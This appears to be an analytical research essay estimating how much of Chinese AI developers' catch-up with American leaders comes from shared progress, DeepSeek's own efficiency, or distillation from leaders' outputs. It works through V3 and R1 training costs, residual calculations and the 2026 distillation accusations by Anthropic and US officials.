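Epoch's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* favors the explanation based on compute. Its author, Anson Ho, guesses that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers hasn't changed much, and that this is why the capability gap hasn't either. Ho calls this a weak guess, noting that there isn't enough data on companies' total compute, and that the gap in training compute, for which data exist, has grown somewhat. Ho adds that the largest training runs don't always produce the best models, and that the race to build reasoning models brought an unusually large efficiency gain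 that had little to do with compute. When Epoch AI compared training compute in 49 Chinese language models and 60 from elsewhere, it warned that its coverage of Chinese models might be worse.

The lag has also changed too much for a constant compute gap to explain. If a is 6, a 14-month lag means the leader has 53 times the follower's effective compute, while a 4-month lag means it has 3 times. If compute alone explained the change, the leader's advantage would have had to shrink about 17-fold between 2024 and 2026, but the gap in training compute grew.

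Faster progress could account for part of the change. Since reasoning models appeared, the best ECI scores have risen more than twice as fast as those of models that don't reason. If growth in effective compute sped up in the same proportion, a 14-month lag would shrink to six months with no change in R. That fits the first model better than the second. But Chinese companies were also gaining experience during those years, and may have been training more heavily on the leaders' outputs. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. Possible reasons include distillation, training for visible benchmarks, and the general ease of following a path someone else has found.

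Amazon's Ergo is another reason to be careful with explanations based on national compute totals. Amazon faces no American export controls at home, yet Ergo was about three months further behind than Moonshot's model. We don't know how much compute Amazon chose to use for Ergo.

The compute ratio may soon change enough to provide a better test. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. Chinese chipmakers, meanwhile, have had trouble producing enough good chips. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, reported that fewer than half of the chips from SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, were usable, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. They expected China to remain at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade. If the leaders' advantage doubled every year, the lag would grow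 by two to three months a year under the first model. If the lag instead stays at three or four months, including on private tests and after allowing for unreleased models, followers must be getting more out of their compute, and copying would be one of the likelier reasons.

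## How much of DeepSeek's cost advantage is left after adjusting for time?

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, is the best-known example of cheap catch-up. It released V3, an ordinary language model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, a month later. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests for what looked like a tiny fraction of the cost, and Nvidia's share price fell about 17%. DeepSeek also published what its training runs cost, so the figures for its costs are much more reliable than those for the leaders' costs.

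### What DeepSeek's published costs cover

Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which comes to $5.6 million at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 until September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published a revised version of the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
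| V3 | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |
| R1-Zero, a first version that learned to reason by trial and error | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.87 million |

CTV News reported that DeepSeek spent $294,000 on training R1, but that figure covers only the three later stages, which made up 5% of the total cost.

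Some people doubted that V3 could have been so cheap, but the figure is easy to check. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the standard approximation gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI calculated that DeepSeek's chips would have needed to run at only about 23% of their rated speed to do this in the reported time. It considered the cost, if anything, high for a model of this design and found no evidence of underreporting. (Outsiders can't verify the number of tokens, though.)

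The published costs cover only the final runs. DeepSeek first tested R1's methods on a smaller model, using other chips that it didn't count. The research firm SemiAnalysis says the costs also leave out work on new designs, data collection and salaries. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, which would put DeepSeek's compute bill at $7 million to $23 million. If final runs made up the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as they did at MiniMax or Z.ai, the bill would be $26 million to $48 million.

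Buying the chips costs far more than using them to train one model. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the training run cost only about $40 million in hardware depreciation and electricity. According to press reports, DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion, so it shows no saving on chip purchases. Comparing V3's $5.6 million with the $800 million makes DeepSeek's spending look over a hundred times lower, but the first figure is for using chips and the second is for buying them.

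### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

Shortly after R1 came out, Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that V3 cost roughly what the existing trend would have predicted. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and was arguing for stricter controls on chip exports. But Amodei also knew what Anthropic's own models had cost. The argument goes like this:

1. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls about 4× a year, counting both better methods and better hardware.
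2. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before Amodei wrote the essay. By the time of writing, an equally good model should have cost 3 to 4 times less.
3. V3 was worse than Sonnet, by an amount that Amodei thinks is worth at least another factor of 2 in training cost.
4. V3 could therefore have cost about 8 times less than Sonnet and still have been on trend.

Amodei wouldn't give an exact cost for Sonnet, only "a few $10M's". If it cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, and an eightfold fall in costs over time would explain the whole saving. That fall would leave part of the saving unexplained only if Sonnet cost more than about $45 million.

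The factor of 8 is a little too high, because DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, before Amodei wrote. Amodei puts the two models 7 to 10 months apart. Over that time, a trend of 4× a year would cut costs by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2, or 4.5 to 6.3 after allowing for V3's lower quality. V3's factor of 5.4 is within that range, so it still looks roughly on trend.

The 4× rate is a guess, but a fairly cautious one, because it is slightly below the lowest combined trend we considered reasonable (4.5× a year). The argument depends more on the third step, which is also a judgment. If V3 had been as good as Sonnet, the trend price would have been $9.4 million to $13.4 million, and λ would be between about 41% and 58%.

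Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek had trained on American models' outputs, and the argument shows only that copying isn't needed to explain V3's price.

### GPT-4 and V3

We can repeat the exercise with training compute, which avoids the question of chip prices. The residual is what remains of the follower's advantage after we divide by the software trend:

residual = (leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ a^t

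λ = 1 − (1 ÷ residual)

A residual of 1 means that the trend accounts for the whole difference in compute. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6.4 times as much as V3. If software progress cuts the compute needed by 3× a year, it would have cut it by a factor of 7.1 in the 1.79 years between the two releases. Dividing 6.4 by 7.1 gives a residual of 0.9, which leaves nothing to attribute to leakage. At faster rates of progress, DeepSeek used much more compute than the trend predicts.

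This comparison slightly understates DeepSeek's efficiency, because V3 is a better model than GPT-4 and beats even its successor, GPT-4o, on many tests. Matching V3 with GPT-4's methods would have taken more compute than GPT-4 used, so the true residual is higher than 0.9. Still, the gap between GPT-4 and V3 is weak evidence of copying, because an ordinary rate of progress would produce a similar gap.

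### o1 and R1

The second comparison, between R1 and OpenAI's o1, looks much more suspicious. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and R1 came out 0.36 years later. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1's at about 4 × 10²⁵, ten times as much, though it calls the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate". At 3× a year, four months of progress accounts for a factor of only 1.5, which leaves a residual of 6.8 and a λ of 85%. Even at 20× a year, the residual is 3.4.

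The result changes a lot if OpenAI finished o1 well before announcing it, which Epoch AI thinks is likely. If it finished six months before the announcement, the residual falls to 3.9 with costs falling 3× a year and to 1.4 at 10× a year, and nothing is left at 20×.

The starting date could arguably be later, too. The o1 scores in DeepSeek's paper are for a version dated December 17, 2024, about a month before R1, and starting from that date would raise the residual to 8 or 9.

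I think the best dates to use are the base models' release dates, because training those models took nearly all the compute. In its guess for o1, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute to teach it to reason. R1's base is V3. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, 0.62 years before V3. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 11.6 times V3's.

| Comparison | Compute ratio | Years apart | Residual, a = 3 | a = 6 | a = 10 | a = 20 |
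|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and V3 | 6.4 | 1.79 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| o1 and R1, from o1's announcement | 10 | 0.36 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| o1 and R1, from six months earlier | 10 | 0.86 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o and V3 | 11.6 | 0.62 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

In the last row, the residual is roughly 2 to 6, so adjusting for time cuts DeepSeek's advantage over OpenAI's 2024 models by half or more but doesn't remove it.

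The tenfold ratio between o1 and R1 may be slightly too low. Epoch AI's figure for R1 probably includes its earlier estimate that reasoning training took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. That estimate assumed the model generated 65,536 answers for each training step. *Nature*'s version of the R1 paper gives 512, and reasoning training actually cost less than a third of the estimate. R1's total is therefore probably closer to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would raise the o1 residuals by about 15%.

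### The same sums in dollars

Dollar comparisons also reflect hardware prices, so we divide by the full cost trend, (h × a)^t. We also need to price both models in the same way. GPT-4's $40 million covers electricity and the value its hardware lost during training, while V3's $5.6 million is what renting the chips would have cost. Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices give totals about twice as high on average, so a comparable figure for GPT-4 is about $80 million, or 14 times V3's cost. With h at 1.5 and a at 3, the trend lowers costs by a factor of 15 over 1.79 years. The residual is about 1, which agrees with the comparison in FLOP. Using the $40 million instead would halve the residual, but only because the two models' costs were measured differently.

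For o1, we have to convert a guess about compute, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, into dollars. Epoch AI's formula, with 30% utilization and chips at $2 an hour, gives $75 million, about 13 times DeepSeek's $5.87 million for V3 and R1 together. Counting from o1's announcement, the residual is 7.5 if a is 3 and 4.9 if a is 10. But across the usual ranges for utilization and chip prices, o1 could have cost from $48 million to $225 million, and the residual at a = 10 could be from 3 to 15.

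The low end of that range seems more plausible to me. Epoch AI's compute estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is close to its guess for o1, and Amodei's figure of a "few $10M's" for Sonnet is closer to $48 million than to $225 million.

It isn't clear that we should subtract any hardware progress. The H800 is a restricted version of the H100, from the same generation of chips that American developers were already using, so DeepSeek didn't have newer hardware than its rivals. Leaving out the hardware factor raises the residual from 4.9 to 5.6. Comparing dollar costs therefore adds uncertainty but little information beyond the FLOP comparison.

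### What else the residual contains

A residual of 2 to 6 isn't large by industry standards. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which came out five months earlier. Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3, on better chips (H100s), and performed about as well or worse. Data Phoenix puts Llama's cost at just over $60 million at DeepSeek's rate of $2 an hour. In FLOP, the residual is 7.2 if a is 3 and 4.3 if a is 10, about the same as for o1. But DeepSeek can't have learned its efficiency from Meta, because Meta's own model was much less efficient.

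Part of V3's efficiency came from DeepSeek's own research. In mid-2024, for example, DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention, which compresses what the model stores about earlier text. Epoch AI credits improvements like this for V3's large lead over Llama 3 70B, which took about twice as much compute to train. Amodei, who had an incentive to downplay V3, called its innovations genuine and impressive.

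The compute figure for GPT-4o is an even bigger problem. OpenAI hasn't published one, so Epoch AI estimated it from benchmark scores, using the compute other models had needed to score as well. It fitted this relationship to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Dividing the estimate by V3's compute therefore shows mainly that DeepSeek was more efficient than those models, and we learn little about OpenAI. If OpenAI was unusually efficient too, the estimate for GPT-4o is too high, and so is the guess for o1.

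When Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, V3's predecessor, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 4.6 times the true figure of 1.0 × 10²⁴. If the estimate for GPT-4o is too high by that same factor of 4.6, its residual against V3 falls from 5.9 to 1.3 at 3× a year, and from 2.8 to 0.6 at 10×.

Epoch AI's best guess in January 2025 gives some reason to suspect an error in that direction. It put DeepSeek about six months behind the leading American developers in software efficiency. If so, OpenAI could have trained a model like V3 with less compute than DeepSeek used. Then either GPT-4o took much less compute than estimated, or OpenAI used more than it needed to reach V3's level.

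R1 also isn't quite as good as o1. Of the 11 results that DeepSeek reported for both, o1 won six.

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

The widest gap is on obscure facts, which a model learns mainly in pre-training, the stage that uses most of the compute. R1 therefore seems to match o1 best on the skills that took the least compute to add. If we apply to o1 the same factor of 2 that Amodei applied to Sonnet, the residuals measured from o1's announcement drop to 3.4 if costs fall 3× a year and to 2.2 if they fall 10× a year.

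None of these adjustments corrects for the leakage already in the trend, and correcting for it would raise λ again. The errors in the compute figures alone are large enough that we can't rule out a λ of either zero or 80% for R1.

### Why so many reasoning models followed o1

DeepSeek wasn't the only developer to follow OpenAI's o1 quickly. By the end of 2024, DeepSeek had released R1-Lite-Preview, an early version of R1, and Alibaba had released QwQ-32B-Preview. Epoch AI notes that some of the companies that followed o1 within months used several times less compute. When many developers succeed so soon, we should look for an explanation that doesn't depend on one company's special access to OpenAI.

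Amodei's explanation is that reasoning training was so new that small sums bought large improvements. A developer that spent $1 million on it instead of $100,000 could make huge gains if it already had a strong base model. R1-Zero's reasoning training, for example, cost $202,000 and raised its score on AIME, a high-school math competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Amodei called this stage a "crossover point" and expected it to end once companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on such training.

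A yearly trend spreads falling costs evenly over time, so it accounts for only a small improvement over four months, even if a new method has just made one skill much cheaper for everybody with a good base model. Some of what looks like leakage in the o1 comparison may therefore be a sudden jump in shared progress.

The news that o1 worked can't explain much of the tenfold gap in compute, because nearly all of that gap is between GPT-4o and V3, neither of which is a reasoning model. Leakage could explain the gap only if it reduced the compute needed to train V3.

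### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's outputs?

In January 2025, the press reported that researchers at OpenAI believed DeepSeek had used OpenAI models' outputs to train R1. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek denied this during the peer review of its *Nature* paper, telling the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

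The training method makes the denial plausible. For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. A program then checked them, for example by comparing a math answer with the known solution or by running code against tests. Each answer got a score:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training then made answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. This doesn't require answers from a stronger model. To make R1's writing easier to read, DeepSeek first trained it on a few thousand examples of R1-Zero's reasoning that people and V3 had rewritten, and later added about 600,000 reasoning examples from its own partly trained model. DeepSeek also couldn't have collected o1's full reasoning just by using the product, because OpenAI showed users only the final answer.

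Two outside readers found the paper's rebuttal fairly persuasive. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but thought other laboratories' replications showed that the recipe probably works without them. For estimating λ, whether the recipe works without those examples matters more than whether DeepSeek copied any, because copying would have saved it little if it could have reached the same result on its own.

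The denial is about reasoning examples, so it doesn't cover R1's roughly 200,000 non-reasoning examples, for which DeepSeek reused part of V3's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek also acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly, though it says it didn't include them on purpose. Any developer that collected the same pages would have received the same help, so this looks more like shared progress than an advantage specific to DeepSeek. Nobody has measured how much it saved.

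Even if the accusation about R1 is true, it concerns a small part of DeepSeek's costs. Suppose that, without OpenAI's outputs, the reasoning stage would have cost ten times as much, or $2.9 million instead of $294,000. V3 and R1 together would then have cost $8.5 million instead of $5.9 million. That is a λ of 31%, equivalent to a residual of only about 1.4. To account for a residual of 4 or 5, copied outputs would have to have made V3 itself several times cheaper. The January 2025 accusation came with no public estimate of how much data DeepSeek had taken, unlike some of the accusations Anthropic made in 2026.

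## How much does training on a leader's outputs save?

Distillation has the best evidence of any leakage channel. Researchers can test it on open models, and companies that sell access to their models can count how often a rival uses them. Only the tests measure distillation's effect on capability, but most of the public accusations of 2026 rest on usage counts.

### What a follower can learn from outputs

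In this debate, distillation means training on another model's outputs, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the word comes from a narrower technique, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next word.

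Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 90% and "Sydney" 4%. A developer that owns the teacher can train its student on all the probabilities, but a customer sees only the word that the teacher picked. Training reduces one of these two quantities:

learning from outputs: −log q(w)

matching probabilities: −Σ p(v) log q(v)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a word, q is the student's, w is the word the teacher wrote, and the sum covers every word v it could have written. If the teacher picks words according to p, the average of the first quantity over many answers approaches the second. Training on outputs therefore teaches the student the same thing as training on the full probabilities, but more slowly. A customer would need to ask about 25 times, on average, to see "Sydney" once. Sellers of closed models don't reveal the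 full probabilities, so an outside follower has to learn from the text.

Followers can still learn a lot from the text. A worked solution shows the steps of an argument, and a record of a coding session shows what the model tried after its program failed. Followers can also have the leader's model grade their own model's answers, write practice tasks or clean up data they already own. Lambert thinks most distillation is this kind of data processing, which uses many tokens to produce a few good training examples. Adding the results to a training pipeline also takes research, because training on some models' outputs unexpectedly makes the follower's model worse.

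### What the follower still has to train itself

The best models also learn through large-scale reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The attempts have to come from the model in training, because a leader's answers don't show which of that model's own habits lead to mistakes. Lambert points out that generating attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, so a follower can't avoid that compute by using another model's outputs.

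Chinese developers run reinforcement learning themselves. According to Interconnects' summary of published training recipes, Moonshot fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 on examples and then used reinforcement learning for coding, vision, reasoning and agentic work (long tasks a model carries out by itself, using tools). Z.ai's GLM-5 went through three stages of reinforcement learning after fine-tuning.

Outputs can make reinforcement learning cheaper by giving it a better starting point. R1-Zero learned by comparing its 16 answers to each question, so it learned nothing from a question if all 16 were wrong. If p is now the chance that a single answer is right, the chance that at least one of them is right is

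1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

If a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts, 16 attempts per question will produce a correct answer on only 1.6% of questions. If training on some of the leader's worked solutions raises its success rate to 5%, that share rises to 56%, and the same compute produces 35 times as many questions the model can learn from. A model that already succeeds 30% of the time gains almost nothing, because it already gets at least one correct answer on nearly every question. Training on a leader's outputs should therefore save the most on tasks the follower's model can hardly do. R1-Zero could start without worked solutions because its base model could already solve some competition problems.

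### Experiments with distilled models

DeepSeek trained several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, on R1's outputs. Scores collected by Epoch AI show that the gains depend heavily on the skill tested. AIME and MATH are sets of competition math problems, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
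| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

If Alibaba trained every size on the same amount of text, the 7B model took less than a quarter as much pre-training compute as the 32B model. The 7B model did nearly as well on MATH, but scored 13 points lower on GPQA and 17 points lower on AIME. Epoch AI finds that distillation cuts the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. It distrusts these figures because they differ so much between the two tests. The saving on MATH may look large partly because the test is too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

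None of the students matched R1 on any of the three tests. The 32B model, which uses nearly as many parameters per token as its teacher, was still 9 points behind on GPQA, so part of the apparent saving comes from accepting a weaker model. Distillation from a closed leader would probably work less well than it did here, because DeepSeek could train on R1's complete reasoning, whereas customers of closed models usually see much less.

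The savings appear smaller across a wider range of tests. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, which for models of equal size means about a sixth of the training compute. Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper bound on distillation's contribution, because Olmo 3's developers also made other improvements.

Even that bound covers only the compute used to train Olmo 3. Lambert says the team also used millions of chip-hours to generate synthetic data. That is a large omission, since DeepSeek trained all of V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, though on different chips. A follower that buys finished outputs pays for such work through the seller's prices, and a comparison of training runs leaves out that payment too.

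OpenAI's "mini" models give another indication of the savings. Epoch AI thinks, based on their speed, that they may have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the smaller models do worse on tests of factual knowledge, and fewer parameters don't necessarily mean less training. OpenAI could also train on GPT-5's full output probabilities, which a competitor couldn't.

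In Epoch AI's essay, Anson Ho concludes from this evidence that distillation may reduce the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Ho calls this a weak guess. It's the best public estimate of the effect on capability, but it rests on a few models and on savings measured in tokens, parameters and compute, which are hard to convert into one another.

### From an efficiency gain to λ

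A fivefold saving in compute gives an imitation advantage of 80% only if it applies to everything the follower pays for. If the leader's outputs cut a share s of the follower's bill by a factor k, and the outputs themselves cost nothing, then

λ = s × (1 − 1 ÷ k)

If outputs make a fifth of the work five times cheaper, λ is 16%. If they do so for half of the work, λ is 40%. Any payment for the outputs lowers λ. The share s may be modest when outputs mainly help with fine-tuning, because the follower still has to pre-train a large model and pay for its own reinforcement learning.

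The savings also depend on the follower's alternatives, so one leader's outputs are worth the most in areas where no other model is as good. The experiments show what distillation adds for a developer with no substitute, but a real follower has other options, including other companies' models. By February 2026, many models were good enough at math to generate training data for it. In agentic work, Lambert thought Claude Opus 4.6 was more well-rounded than any rival, though he expected that advantage to fade within months.

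Kevin Xu, an investor who visited most of the leading Chinese developers and writes the blog Interconnected, describes distillation as a way around a shortage of training data. American developers can buy data from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, but Xu found no comparable industry in China. One team told his group it had given up on Chinese suppliers because the quality was poor. Xu considers this shortage much easier to fix than China's shortage of advanced chipmaking equipment, and expects that losing access to American models' outputs would set some developers back only temporarily. His judgments are about the effect on capability and are based on conversations, not measurements.

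Xu also argued that developers inside large technology companies need distillation less, because they can train on data from the rest of the business, and noted that Anthropic hadn't publicly accused any of them of it. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it has reported. This weakens Xu's argument, though Alibaba could use Claude heavily without needing it as much as a small company does.

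### Does distillation help the follower more than the leader?

Epoch AI applies a test of asymmetry to anything that is supposed to help developers with less compute. If a technique makes both sides equally more efficient, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. To narrow the gap, the technique has to help the follower more:

remaining gap = compute gap × leader's gain ÷ follower's gain

Leaders use distillation too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that frontier developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Lambert says they keep some models internal just to generate data. The table shows why this matters by starting from a tenfold compute gap and converting what remains into the lag we would expect if effective compute grows 30-fold a year (fivefold from compute and sixfold from software).

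| Follower's gain | Leader's gain | Remaining gap | Expected lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10× | 8.1 months |
| 4× | 4× | 10× | 8.1 months |
| 4× | 2× | 5× | 5.7 months |
| 4× | None | 2.5× | 3.2 months |

Shared progress and a tenfold compute gap don't explain lags of three or four months. A fourfold gain from training on a leader's outputs would be enough to explain them if only the follower benefited. If leaders gain half as much from the same technique, it would only partly explain them.

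Epoch AI thinks distillation favors followers more clearly than the other ways of catching up do. Leaders are at least as likely as followers to invent new methods, and know-how flows both ways. But a follower that trains on a leader's outputs learns from a model stronger than any it has built, while the leader has no stronger outside model to learn from.

Some borrowing also goes the other way. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers that build products on Chinese open models. This makes distillation less one-sided only if it improves frontier models, and a company can build a good product on a Chinese model without improving them.

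Xu and Lambert disagree over whether a student model can overtake its teacher. Xu says it can't, but that its developers can find other ways to get ahead. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet was once better than Claude Opus. He thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus. He considers it possible but unlikely that a Chinese model trained on the outputs of American models will pass the frontier in the same way.

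The asymmetry test shows whether the leader or the follower gains an advantage, so it doesn't estimate λ. If training on a leader's outputs halves a follower's costs, λ is 50%, even if the leader also halves its own costs by distilling its own models.

### How much of Claude's output did Chinese developers use?

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had breached its terms by generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had "high confidence" about which company ran each campaign. The last column of the table assumes, as Lambert does, that an exchange contains 10,000 to 25,000 tokens.

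| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, censorship-safe answers | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use, vision | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | 130–325 billion |

Lambert rounds the total for Moonshot and MiniMax to 150–400 billion tokens and concludes that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. For comparison, Olmo 3's team fine-tuned it on a dataset of 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would be very reasonable. His estimate of volume depends heavily on the assumed length of an exchange. At 1,000 tokens each, the same exchanges would contain 16 billion tokens. Long coding sessions can also repeat earlier text in every exchange, which would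 make the amount of new material smaller than the total.

The number of exchanges isn't enough to judge how much they helped DeepSeek, because we would also need to know how it used the data. Lambert thinks 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and probably came from a small team. But by his own conversion, they could contain up to 3.8 billion tokens, and Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion are enough to distill R1 into another model. Lambert may still be right, since some of the exchanges were for grading or for rewriting answers on politically sensitive subjects.

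MiniMax may have paid little for the data relative to its value. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, it would have paid $1.3 million to $3.3 million, or about 1–2% of the $141 million that Denain and Wu attribute to the company's research and development compute. Lambert describes buying outputs as a way for companies to get more compute when they can't get enough chips. Writing the outputs takes fairly little computation, and most of their value comes from the much larger amount of computation and research that went into the teacher. If a teacher uses 100 billion parameters per token, writing 400 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²² FLOP, or 2% of what DeepSeek used to train V3.

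Anthropic's conclusion is about capability. Anthropic says that the accused companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models, and uses this to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. It published no estimate of how much worse those companies' models would have been without the extracted material. It did observe that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This suggests that MiniMax expected the newer outputs to be more useful, but it doesn't show how much they helped.

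Lambert accepts that Anthropic has reason to be concerned, but doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training or that its effect would be easy to see in the lag between American and Chinese models. He expects distillation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, although he thinks Claude's agentic work made its outputs more valuable for training in early 2026 than before. These are an experienced developer's opinions, and he has no measurement of the effect either.

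### What US officials and SCSP concluded

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April 2026 memo in which Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused mainly Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" distillation. According to ASIS International, Kratsios warned that distillation could let foreign companies undercut American ones with much cheaper models that seem about as good on certain tests. This claim is cautious, because a model can match another on selected tests and still be worse in general use. His warning also doesn't include an estimate of how large the effect is.

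In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA went further, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting capabilities from American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reports. That is a strong claim about how much distillation helped, but the figures reported from the advisory, such as the billions of tokens Z.ai is said to have extracted from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, measure the volume of extraction.

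The agencies also objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the data it got through distillation. The figure does cover only the final run, but adding what DeepSeek paid for outputs might change it very little. The relevant amount is what equally good data would have cost without American models. It also isn't clear how much of the data could have reached V3's pre-training, because the agencies date DeepSeek's distillation campaigns from late 2024, and DeepSeek was already training V3 that November and December.

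Other commentators have also drawn conclusions about capability from the amount of use. Just Security argues that the February 2026 disclosures clearly show that Chinese efficiency gains didn't come from engineering alone. That may well be true, but the disclosures don't show whether training on a leader's outputs produced 5% of the gains or half. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) are more careful in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They separate Chinese developers' own compute, talent and data from help from the United States, and call distillation's influence "plausibly significant".

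The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, collected Anthropic's figures in a report published in October 2026. The report's interactive companion, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, lists at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude by four companies. Alibaba accounts for over 28.8 million of them between April 22 and June 5, 2026, or about 640,000 a day. SCSP labels all of these figures as allegations by Anthropic that nobody has independently verified.

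On capability, SCSP is more cautious than the officials. It acknowledges that Chinese companies have made real engineering gains and that benchmark data alone can't separate those gains from the effects of distillation. In its chart of Epoch's capability index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. If the campaigns began in late 2024, the gap widened during most of their first year. Distillation could still have kept it from widening further, but the chart can't show whether it did.

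### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that rivaled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on important benchmarks. Within about a week, Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Fable 5, on a large scale. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called it a "heist". Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several AI experts objected to the lack of evidence and pointed out that a model's output isn't under copyright. Whether any copying was lawful doesn't affect how much money it saved.

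Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Fable 5 had become public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. These dates may be wrong, since scaling01 puts Fable 5's launch 37 days before K3's. Either interval is too short to pre-train a model of K3's size, so Fable 5's outputs can't explain how Moonshot got its base model.

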